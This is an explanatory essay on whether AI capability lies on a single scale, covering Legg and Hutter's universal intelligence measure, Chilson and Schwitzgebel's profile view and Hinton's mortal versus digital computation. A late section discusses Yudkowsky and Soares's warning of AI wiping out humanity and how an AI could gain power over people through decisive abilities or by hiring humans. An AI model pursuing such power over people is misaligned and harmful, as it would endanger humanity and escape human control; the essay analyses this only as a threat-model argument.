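# Is AI capability one scale, or do digital and biological intelligence differ in kind?

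## The two positions and what each predicts

The single-scale view holds that one quantity ranks all thinking systems, at least roughly, and that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in that quantity. People usually picture this scale as a ladder, with simple programs at the bottom, then animals, then humans, and machines more intelligent than any human at the top.

The difference-in-kind view holds that digital computers and brains have different abilities because they are made of different material or compute in physically different ways. The philosopher David Pearce, for instance, argues in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) that digital computers cannot have unified conscious minds and so cannot grasp some of what brains can. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts digital machines that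 can all run the same model with analog computation that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware.

The profile view lies between these two positions. On this view, a system has many partly independent abilities, so describing it takes a list of levels rather than a single number. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the main statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that goals and environments are too numerous and varied to combine into one score without arbitrary choices. A profile theorist can therefore reject the single scale and still think that it makes no difference what a mind is made of.

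### How the single scale arose

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good proposed that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected them to go on to match a human baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He considered the possibility of a ceiling, where machines would have immense memories and great speed but produce work that looked uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note on the same page, however, the editor suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, such as those in psychical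 research, because they could take clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language".

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A machine that surpassed people at machine design alone could also start this cycle. Later writers nevertheless described the explosion in terms of levels of intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and treated superhuman intellect as the essence of the event. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as an explosion to "ever-greater levels of intelligence".

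The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the scale a unit. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, measured computers in calculations per second for each $1,000 of their price and placed brains on the same axis. His estimate for one human brain multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

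Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. Because he assumed faster than exponential growth, the dates would move by only a few years even if the estimate were off by several factors of ten. But he also wrote that such hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that human-level ability, in which he included music, movement and the response to emotion, depends on how the hardware is organized. His axis therefore tracks the price of computation, and it is a further claim that ability rises as computation gets cheaper. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) complains that people argue about whether to move the chart's labels left or right and hardly ever ask whether brains belong on it at all.

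The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the stages their current form. Narrow AI does one kind of task, as the chess computer Deep Blue did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) handles a wide range of tasks, usually at about human level. Superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the popular version, in which AI rises from zero to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and moments later passes the physicist Ed Witten.

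Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model, by which they mean that the ranking is linear, not the speed of progress. Forecasting exponential growth in intelligence requires treating it as a single quantity, just as forecasting steady growth does.

Bostrom's own view is looser than the ladder. In the AI Podcast interview *Nick Bostrom*, he said that the idea of "human equivalent" starts to break down on close inspection, and he described a search engine as superhuman at retrieving information but incapable of a vast number of other things. Intelligence can also increase in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly quicker than one. The single-scale view is therefore defensible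 only as a claim that systems can be roughly ranked by intelligence.

### Three questions that people run together

Researchers usually study whether AI systems differ along one dimension by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the example of BIG-Bench, which covers fields from law and medicine to mathematics and social reasoning and combines the results. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single statistical variable, called the general factor, may summarize most of the differences between models.

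A separate question is whether people and AI systems share the same dimension or dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests. In people, a good score may go with a broader set of abilities, but it need not in a machine that reaches the answers by another route. A ranking that works among people, or among machines, may therefore fail when the two groups are mixed. Conversely, people and machines might share separate scales for memory, vision and planning even if there is no overall scale.

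If digital and biological intelligence do differ in kind, the difference could come from the substrate (the physical medium in which a system computes, such as neurons or silicon chips), the architecture (how the system arranges its processing), the training, or the body or lack of one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention most of these together, noting that AI systems have an unfamiliar architecture, limited data, no evolutionary history, goals that their makers impose, and an inorganic substrate. Today's systems differ from people in all these respects. If a model trained only on text misjudges whether a stack of crates will topple, the cause may be its silicon substrate, but it may also be that the model has never lifted a crate. Isolating the effect of the substrate would require a comparison that changes the substrate and keeps everything else fixed.

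Many participants answer the substrate question by assuming functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organized and not on its material. A functionalist defines pain as the state that injury causes and that in turn causes flinching, complaint and avoidance, so a silicon system with a state in that role would be in pain. Kurzweil's proposal to move human minds to a "more suitable computational substrate" is in line with this view. But functionalism is a claim about mental states, and the dispute here is about abilities. Pearce, who rejects functionalism, reports that most AI experts would call conscious experience irrelevant to intelligent action, and Bostrom said in his interview that a system could probably be fairly intelligent without being conscious. A defender of the difference-in-kind view who appeals to consciousness therefore has to show both that brains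 have something digital machines lack and that it contributes to their abilities.

The same defender also needs a structural limit, which is something a system cannot do no matter how much training, data or computing power it has. A contingent limit is one that more or different training or engineering could remove. In 1962 nobody could program a computer in ordinary typed language, and Good thought this would become possible only if nearly perfect machine translation did. Engineers have since removed that limit. An example of a structural limit is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. No training will change this. People may well have the same limit, in which case it does not distinguish them from computers.

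The three questions have independent answers, so the two named positions leave out many combinations. Kurzweil holds that capability is one scale and that substrate doesn't matter. Someone else might hold that AI systems share a single scale but people don't fall on it, and that this is only because of their upbringing and bodies. Even Pearce grants that digital machines have great advantages in speed and copying, but he objects to calling a system generally intelligent when it understands nothing of experience.

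### How the same result supports opposite conclusions

Oldenburg and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen trace much of the disagreement to two conceptions of intelligence, intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism, that researchers often leave unstated. Realists claim that intelligence is a single universal computational process, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three claims. They hold that there are several processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing "intelligence" across systems is impossible or meaningless.

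A formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 shows where the two part. It defines the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π,

where the sum runs over all environments μ, V_μ^π measures how well the agent does in an environment, and w_μ is the weight of that environment. The weights let success in one place make up for failure in another, which is how a single number comes out. As Oldenburg and colleagues observe, anyone who assigns them has already assumed that the environments are comparable. A pluralist refuses at exactly this step. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, a method that suits featureless ground and would fail in a forest. A realist sees ants and people solving one problem, path planning under uncertainty, by different means. To a pluralist, the "one problem" exists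 only in the observer's description.

The two conceptions also lead people to interpret the same AI results differently. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did well in many fields but poorly at long-term planning. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, whom Oldenburg and colleagues take as realists, interpret its breadth as an early and incomplete general intelligence, and its poor planning as a missing component that further training might supply. A pluralist interprets the breadth as evidence that huge collections of text contain enough regularities to imitate many kinds of text, and the poor planning as a sign that the machine works in a fundamentally different way from biological intelligence. The poor planning alone doesn't show whether the limit is contingent, as the realist holds, or structural, as the pluralist holds.

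Scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's size and training data to its performance, divide the camps in the same way. Realists see them as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see them as improving performance on tests that people chose. On the pluralist side, Melanie Mitchell borrows Stuart Dreyfus's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4, so she and Bubeck were looking at different results, and the contrast between them shows a difference in attitude more than two readings of the same data.

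Some of this disagreement can be tested. When an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, researchers can replace pass-or-fail scoring with graded scoring and check whether the jump disappears. It is harder to test whether a model that gives correct sums is "doing arithmetic" in the human sense, and pluralists and realists can agree on every output and still disagree about that.

Neither conception exactly matches a position in the dispute. The single-scale view requires only a rough ranking, not one universal process behind it. The profile view allows comparison ability by ability, which strict pluralism rules out. Pluralism also separates ants from birds, which both think with neurons, as firmly as it separates either from a computer, so it is not a theory of substrate. Oldenburg and colleagues expect many researchers to mix the two conceptions, for instance by believing in one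 underlying process but testing each domain separately because no universal measure is feasible yet.

### What each view predicts

The views become testable when their defenders say in advance what patterns they expect. Correlations among AI systems provide evidence about the single-scale and profile views, but little about the difference-in-kind view, because all the systems in the sample run on digital chips. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI count against the single-scale view if they remain hard for AI as models improve. Such tasks support a difference in kind only if they remain hard for AI under every change of training, architecture and body.

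Brain emulation would be a more direct test. Kurzweil proposed slicing and scanning a frozen brain, recording its neurons and connections, and copying the design in a computer. Nobody has done this for a human brain. The single-scale view predicts a result only if it is combined with functionalism, or at least with the assumption that a brain's organization determines its ability. The table includes that assumption because Kurzweil makes it. A mild difference-in-kind view, on which digital machines only need more energy for the same work, would predict that the copy matches the brain's ability. The table uses the stronger version, which predicts that the copy falls short.

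The value of teaming people with AI systems depends on whether the people still have something to add. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming AI in some areas for as long as human and AI architectures differ. On the single-scale view, people contribute less as AI surpasses them.

| | Single-scale view | Profile view | Difference-in-kind view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between benchmarks | Strong and positive across nearly all tasks, also when people join the sample | Strong among related tasks, weaker between unrelated ones, and dependent on training | No prediction for digital systems alone; a different pattern when people join the sample |
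| Tasks easy for people and hard for AI | Few, and fewer as the general level rises | Many; new training removes some and leaves others | Some remain on every digital system, whatever its training |
| Emulation of brains | An accurate copy equals the original, and faster hardware lifts it higher | An accurate copy starts with the human profile | Even an accurate copy lacks some human ability |
| Mixed teams | The weaker partner adds little once the gap is wide | The team can beat both partners while their strengths differ | People keep a lasting role in tasks that need what digital machines lack |

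## Whether minds can be ranked on one line

Ranking all minds on one line requires a rule that turns performance on many tasks into a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the most general such rule in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, whatever their hardware, and claimed that it allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale".

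### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The rewards define the agent's goal. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or practical problem fits this pattern.

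Their formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is the weighted sum introduced earlier with a specific choice of weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ^π, summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
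- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. Most irregular strings of that length have no such program. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because there are infinitely many environments, which makes equal weights impossible, and because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

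Suppose only two environments exist, with descriptions of 3 bits and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one scores 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.063. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.075 and ranks higher.

For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only records which actions led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns in other environments. The crude program gets some reward in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every possible environment, using these same weights, and always takes the action with the highest expected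 reward.

Legg and Hutter are less sure where people rank. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build.

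The formula counts only results. A gigantic table of stored answers would be as intelligent as a brain that earned the same rewards, and consciousness matters only if it affects performance. This still leaves room for the view that digital and biological intelligence differ in kind. Legg and Hutter knew of no upper limit for all feasible machines, but they write that if someone proved one and people scored above it, people would have to contain some element that no computer can reproduce.

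### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A task that takes one line in a language with a built-in command for it may take hundreds in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so changing the machine alters K by at most a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter admitted that the change could still alter the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines are simple.

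Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it can be as large as the scale allows. Their measure is the same except that it covers a slightly wider class of environments and discounts later rewards. One of their constructions is an environment in which the right first action brings full reward forever and the wrong one brings none. They then give this environment a weight of 0.999 and shrink every original weight to a thousandth of its value.

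Say that one agent scored 0.8 with the original weights and another scored 0.3, and that only the weaker agent happens to take the right first action. Their new scores are

stronger agent: 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0008

weaker agent: 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9993.

No weight has shrunk by more than a factor of a thousand, which corresponds to about ten bits of program length. The change in K stays within a constant, as the theory predicts, but the ranking still reverses.

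With similar constructions, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Because the score depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine, they call the measure "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that researchers should consider them unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. Markus Müller looked for the most natural machines by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable probability distribution he needed doesn't exist. Researchers could instead require a short translation from some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard machine.

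A sensible choice of machine may still rank a person above a thermostat, but the formula can't produce a ranking until someone decides which environments count as simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. According to these theorems, if every possible world is equally likely, all methods of learning do equally well on average. Suppose the sky could be blue or green on each of ten days, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. After nine blue days, two sequences remain, one ending in blue and one in green. If all sequences started out equally likely, these two still are, so predicting blue works no better than predicting green. *No Free Lunch versus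 Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years to show how badly the assumption of equal likelihood fits ordinary experience.

Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorems don't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state the exact condition for optimization, the search for the best value of a function. All methods perform equally well over a finite set of functions only if every function is equally likely and the set is closed under shuffling, meaning that reassigning a function's outputs to different inputs always gives another function in the set. They consider practical problems unlikely to meet this condition. Equal weighting also puts most of the weight on nearly random functions, as *Free Lunch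 for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out, and these offer little to learn.

The theorems therefore allow one mind to be better than another at everything people care about. But they do show that ranking learners requires an assumption about which worlds are likely. They don't help anyone choose that assumption, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) criticizes learning theory for leaving the choice to human designers.

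### Weights and dominance

Weights can also decide the ranking when there are only a few everyday tasks. The scores in this table are invented.

| System | Mathematics | Translation | Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 95 |

With equal weights, A averages 63.3 and B averages 66.7, so B ranks higher. If mathematics counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, A leads 70 to 62.5. A university and a hotel would reasonably choose different weights. Both calculations assume an interval scale, on which ten points represent the same amount of ability everywhere in the table.

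C beats B by five points on every task, so it stays five points ahead whatever the weights. C *dominates* B, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If two systems have different scores and neither dominates the other, each does better on some task and will come out ahead if that task is given enough weight.

Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others. Here C ranks above B, but A is unranked relative to both. A single line requires a total order, which ranks every pair.

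Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows, because it ends with the first new task on which the dominated agent does better. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation and then rewards one agent forever for its choice and never rewards the other. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more practical example. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it drove, but Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Any useful comparison has to leave out most conceivable tasks, which means giving them zero weight.

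### The case against linear models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every overall score for intelligence is arbitrary in this way. They imagine a formula, Model X, that divides thinking into types of task, weights the types and combines a system's results on each. The formula might even keep the total low when a system fails badly at something important. In their example, a system scores 3.56 on Model X, but they say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

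They also object to using people as the standard for intelligence. People acquire language easily, but they have small working memories, do arithmetic slowly and cannot detect electric fields in water. Calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it can't play chess would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea. The standard also changes over time. Chess, for example, seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it.

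Their deeper doubt is whether there is any one thing to measure. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear why this should count as the same ability as solving word puzzles. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several specific intellectual abilities and no all-purpose one.

The charge of arbitrariness works well against a ranking of A and B, but it doesn't affect a ranking of B and C. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines have narrower abilities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The charge also weakens if abilities are correlated. If systems that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at translation and cooking, most reasonable weightings will produce much the same order, and Model Y will rarely rank systems differently from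 Model X. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers have to measure how weak these correlations are among AI systems, and Gardner's work on people can't settle that.

Where the correlations are weak, a system can do some tasks very well and others badly. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such systems savants, and *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2026) counts large language models among them. Her term "hyperintelligent AI" covers both savants and superintelligences. In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, she objects to the assumption that machines must become humanlike before they become superintelligent. Today's chatbots already surpass people in several ways, so engineers would have to make them worse at some things to match a normal adult. People who treat humanlike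 behavior as the sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

Someone who thinks minds can be ranked on one line can accept much of this. An AI could equal people overall with a very different mix of strengths, just as climbers who reach a mountain's summit all pass the three-quarter mark, but by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this comparison and answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Their answer restates the charge of arbitrariness, so it is only as strong as that charge.

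They note that many autistic people find the idea of the savant deeply problematic, and they introduce two other terms. *Familiar intelligence* resembles that of typical people in what it does or how it does it, while *strange intelligence* does not. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. Because the terms describe similarity to people, a stranger mind is not necessarily inferior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar view from the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki, who describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" that can exceed people on some dimensions and remain different on others.

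Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the idea to tests of image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) compared such programs to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose experiments indicated that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. The programs make errors that people don't because their method is different. Optical illusions fool people too, and this isn't usually taken as proof that people lack general intelligence.

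Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake on one kind of task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a high IQ score doesn't show broad ability. This is reasonable for single tests, but a tester who blames every failure on the system's strangeness can't learn from failures. Testers have to try many kinds of task and find out how much each failure matters for the work they want done.

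### A wide lead without a single scale

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. Critics have suggested that such warnings depend on treating intelligence as one quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They accept that more computing hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that people far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that AI could surpass people by a similar margin.

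One species can have power over another without being better at everything. A wild chimpanzee can feed itself in a forest where most people would soon go hungry. Yet people can clear that forest or protect it, while chimpanzees have no comparable power over cities. People have this power because they are better at certain things, such as making tools, passing on knowledge and organizing in large groups. To have similar power over people, an AI would likewise need an advantage only in the abilities that confer it.

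Asking who would win a particular contest also makes the weights less arbitrary, because the contest determines them. If success depends entirely on mathematics, A beats B, regardless of how much anyone values cooking. That order applies only to that contest, and another may reverse it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of this. They think Schneider's hyperintelligence is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, and a savant system could still win the contests that matter.

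The chimpanzee comparison is evidence that a wide gap can exist, but it involves two species with broadly similar brains and doesn't show how likely AI is to open such a gap over people. It also makes it easy to overlook that an advantage on the decisive tasks is enough only if weaknesses elsewhere don't prevent the system from using it. Suppose a project needs all three skills in the table and goes only as well as the weakest of them. A then scores 20 and B scores 50, although A is far better at two of the three. An AI that could design a factory but not get it built would be in A's position, unless it could hire people, obtain suitable robots or find a design that avoided the difficulty.

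Even if a structural limit meant that digital machines could never do something that brains can, they might still outdo people by a wide margin, provided that the decisive tasks didn't require that ability or that the machines could get people to supply it. If the ability were indispensable and nobody would supply it, the limit could hold back a machine with enormous strengths everywhere else.

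## Physical differences between digital computers and brains

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, points out that digital machines can copy what they have learned, which brains can't do, but that brains use far less power. He concludes that digital machines are probably better at acquiring knowledge. Pearce agrees that the physical medium matters but expects it to limit digital machines.

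### Copyable and mortal knowledge

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass signals to one another. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and the network learns by changing its weights. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton describes such a network as a simulated brain with pretend neurons and pretend connections.

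A digital computer stores a neural network's weights as numbers. Its transistors use enough power to settle reliably at 0 or 1, so small physical differences between two chips rarely affect the result. Hinton calls digital models immortal because engineers can save the weights, scrap the computer and run the same network on another one.

An analog computer represents a number as a physical quantity such as a voltage. To multiply, it applies a voltage to a component, and the charge that flows each second is the product of the voltage and the component's conductance. Charges from many connections add up by themselves on a shared wire. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University in Canada, this takes roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication than digital multiplication. That matches the 16 × 16 steps needed to multiply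 two 16-bit numbers by long multiplication.

Analog components vary, however. A conductance that should be 3 may be 3.4 on one chip and 2.7 on another. Manufacturers could pay for greater precision, but Hinton proposes letting each network learn to use the quirks of its own chip. He named this *mortal computation* in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). The network's weights would then be "only useful for that specific hardware instance", as he writes in a passage that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes. Brains are mortal in the same way. No two people have the same neurons and connections, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

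*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* also offers a stricter definition, under which a computation is immortal if people can define it by a shared standard such as an instruction set, and mortal if they can't. Makers of digital chips agree on an instruction set, which lists operations that every compatible chip must carry out with the same results, so programmers can write software for the list and ignore the chip underneath. The definition describes how a computation relates to its hardware and doesn't limit the problems that either kind of machine can solve.

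### Learning on hardware that nobody has measured

To learn, a network has to work out which weights to raise and which to lower. Digital networks do this with backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Together, these numbers are called the gradient.

Take a chain with two weights. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the output is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Suppose the correct answer is 5, and define the error as half the squared difference, which is 2. Backpropagation starts from the output, where the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, and works backwards:

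gradient for the second weight: −2 × (2 × 0.5) = −2

gradient for the first weight: −2 × 3 × 2 = −12.

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising the first reduces it about six times as fast. A single backward pass computes such a number for every weight in a network of any size.

Calculating the gradient for the first weight requires the value of the second. If the second weight is nominally 3 but acts like 3.4 on a particular chip, a gradient calculated with 3 is wrong, and such errors can build up over many layers. One alternative is to change each weight slightly and see whether the output improves. This requires no model of the hardware, but testing a trillion weights one at a time would take a trillion trials for a single training step.

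Hinton's 2022 paper proposes another method, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and the other uses false data, such as the same picture with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity, the sum of its units' squared outputs, is high for real data and low for false data. Adjusting a layer therefore requires only that layer's own activity, and the method works even if nobody knows exactly what the hardware between layers is doing. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and picks the one that produces the most activity.

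The forward-forward method learned to recognize handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1.4 percent, but it needed around 60 passes through the training images, compared with about 20 for backpropagation. According to downes.ca, Hinton believed forward-forward could one day replace backpropagation. By his 2023 lecture, though, he argued that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) likewise finds that many brain-inspired learning rules suit analog hardware but don't necessarily match backpropagation on digital hardware.

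In an interview for Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that the brain must be getting gradients somehow, because learning without them is much worse, but that how it does so is a big open question. He told AIhub that biology could surely build something that does backpropagation, since it can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth, but that he was beginning to think the brain probably uses another algorithm.

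The two kinds of learning may also be more similar than they look. In predictive coding, a theory of the brain, neurons predict one another's activity and use local errors to correct their connections. One version can produce the same result as backpropagation. A participant in a forum discussion of this finding, *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation*, doubted that brains use this version because it is inefficient. Another replied that it was slow only because a digital computer was simulating it step by step, and that on brain-like hardware it would settle as fast as signals travel forward. If so, the two rules can lead to the same learned behavior even though they run at different speeds on a given machine.

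### Pooling and teaching

Copies of a digital network can learn in parallel. Suppose two copies start with a weight of 0.50. One trains on data that would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other on data that would lower it by 0.02. Both apply the average change of +0.01 and move to 0.51, so each learns from data that only the other saw. Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different course and end up knowing all thousand. Analog chips can't pool their learning like this, because a weight of 0.51 would have different effects on different chips.

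People have to teach one another instead. A listener hears a sentence and adjusts their connections so that they are more likely to say the same thing. Hinton likens this to distillation, a technique in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The two networks don't need the same hardware or number of weights, so mortal machines can use distillation too.

Hinton estimates that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information. In a quotation on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their changes. Dividing one by the other gives

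10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences.

Someone who heard one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to hear that many.

The comparison is rough. It counts one bit per weight, but a 16-bit format would need sixteen. Hinton's summaries of the advantage range from "millions of times" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* to billions of times in the Queen's lecture. More importantly, the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much the receiver learns. Many of the trillion bits may record tiny adjustments that hardly affect behavior, while a short message like "the bridge is closed" can change a driver's route because the driver already knows so much about bridges.

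Distillation between machines can also carry much more information than speech. If a language model has 32,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), naming the correct one conveys at most about 15 bits. A teacher network can instead supply a probability for every token, and even the tiny probabilities are informative. In Hinton's example, they encode that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. People are limited to a sentence at a time by their mouths and ears, but two analog computers connected by a cable could exchange such lists of probabilities, so this part of Hinton's comparison has little to do with analog computation.

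### Disputes about parallel learning

The abstract for Geoff Hinton's Cambridge lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) attributes the digital advantage to weight sharing and backpropagation. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, disputed Hinton's claims about both.

One reason for caution is that averaging dilutes what a single copy learns. If one of a thousand copies encounters a fact that would raise a weight by 0.04, and the other copies' data would leave that weight unchanged, the average change is 0.00004, so the fact has little effect on the network. Trainers can take larger steps or repeat the example, but larger steps also magnify errors. When all the copies train on similar data, averaging makes the direction of a step more reliable. With a thousand independent samples, random error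 falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, but the network still takes only one step. Copies can learn unrelated subjects in parallel, like Hinton's students dividing up a thousand courses, but they cannot learn calculus in parallel with the algebra it depends on.

A physicist raises different objections in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). Hinton has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The physicist replies that today's large language models don't learn while people use them. Developers do nearly all the training before releasing a version, and a chatbot that seems to learn from a conversation is only reprocessing the stored text, with its weights unchanged. The physicist also denies that copies do exactly the same thing, because rounding and the scheduling of parallel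 calculations can make their results differ slightly.

The objection about rounding is weak, because averaging only needs copies similar enough for a weight to have the same effect in each, and rounding differences are tiny compared with the differences between two brains. The objection about live learning is stronger, because companies don't necessarily do everything that digital hardware allows. Pooling happens during training, when many processors work through different data, so a chatbot in one city doesn't necessarily learn from a conversation in another.

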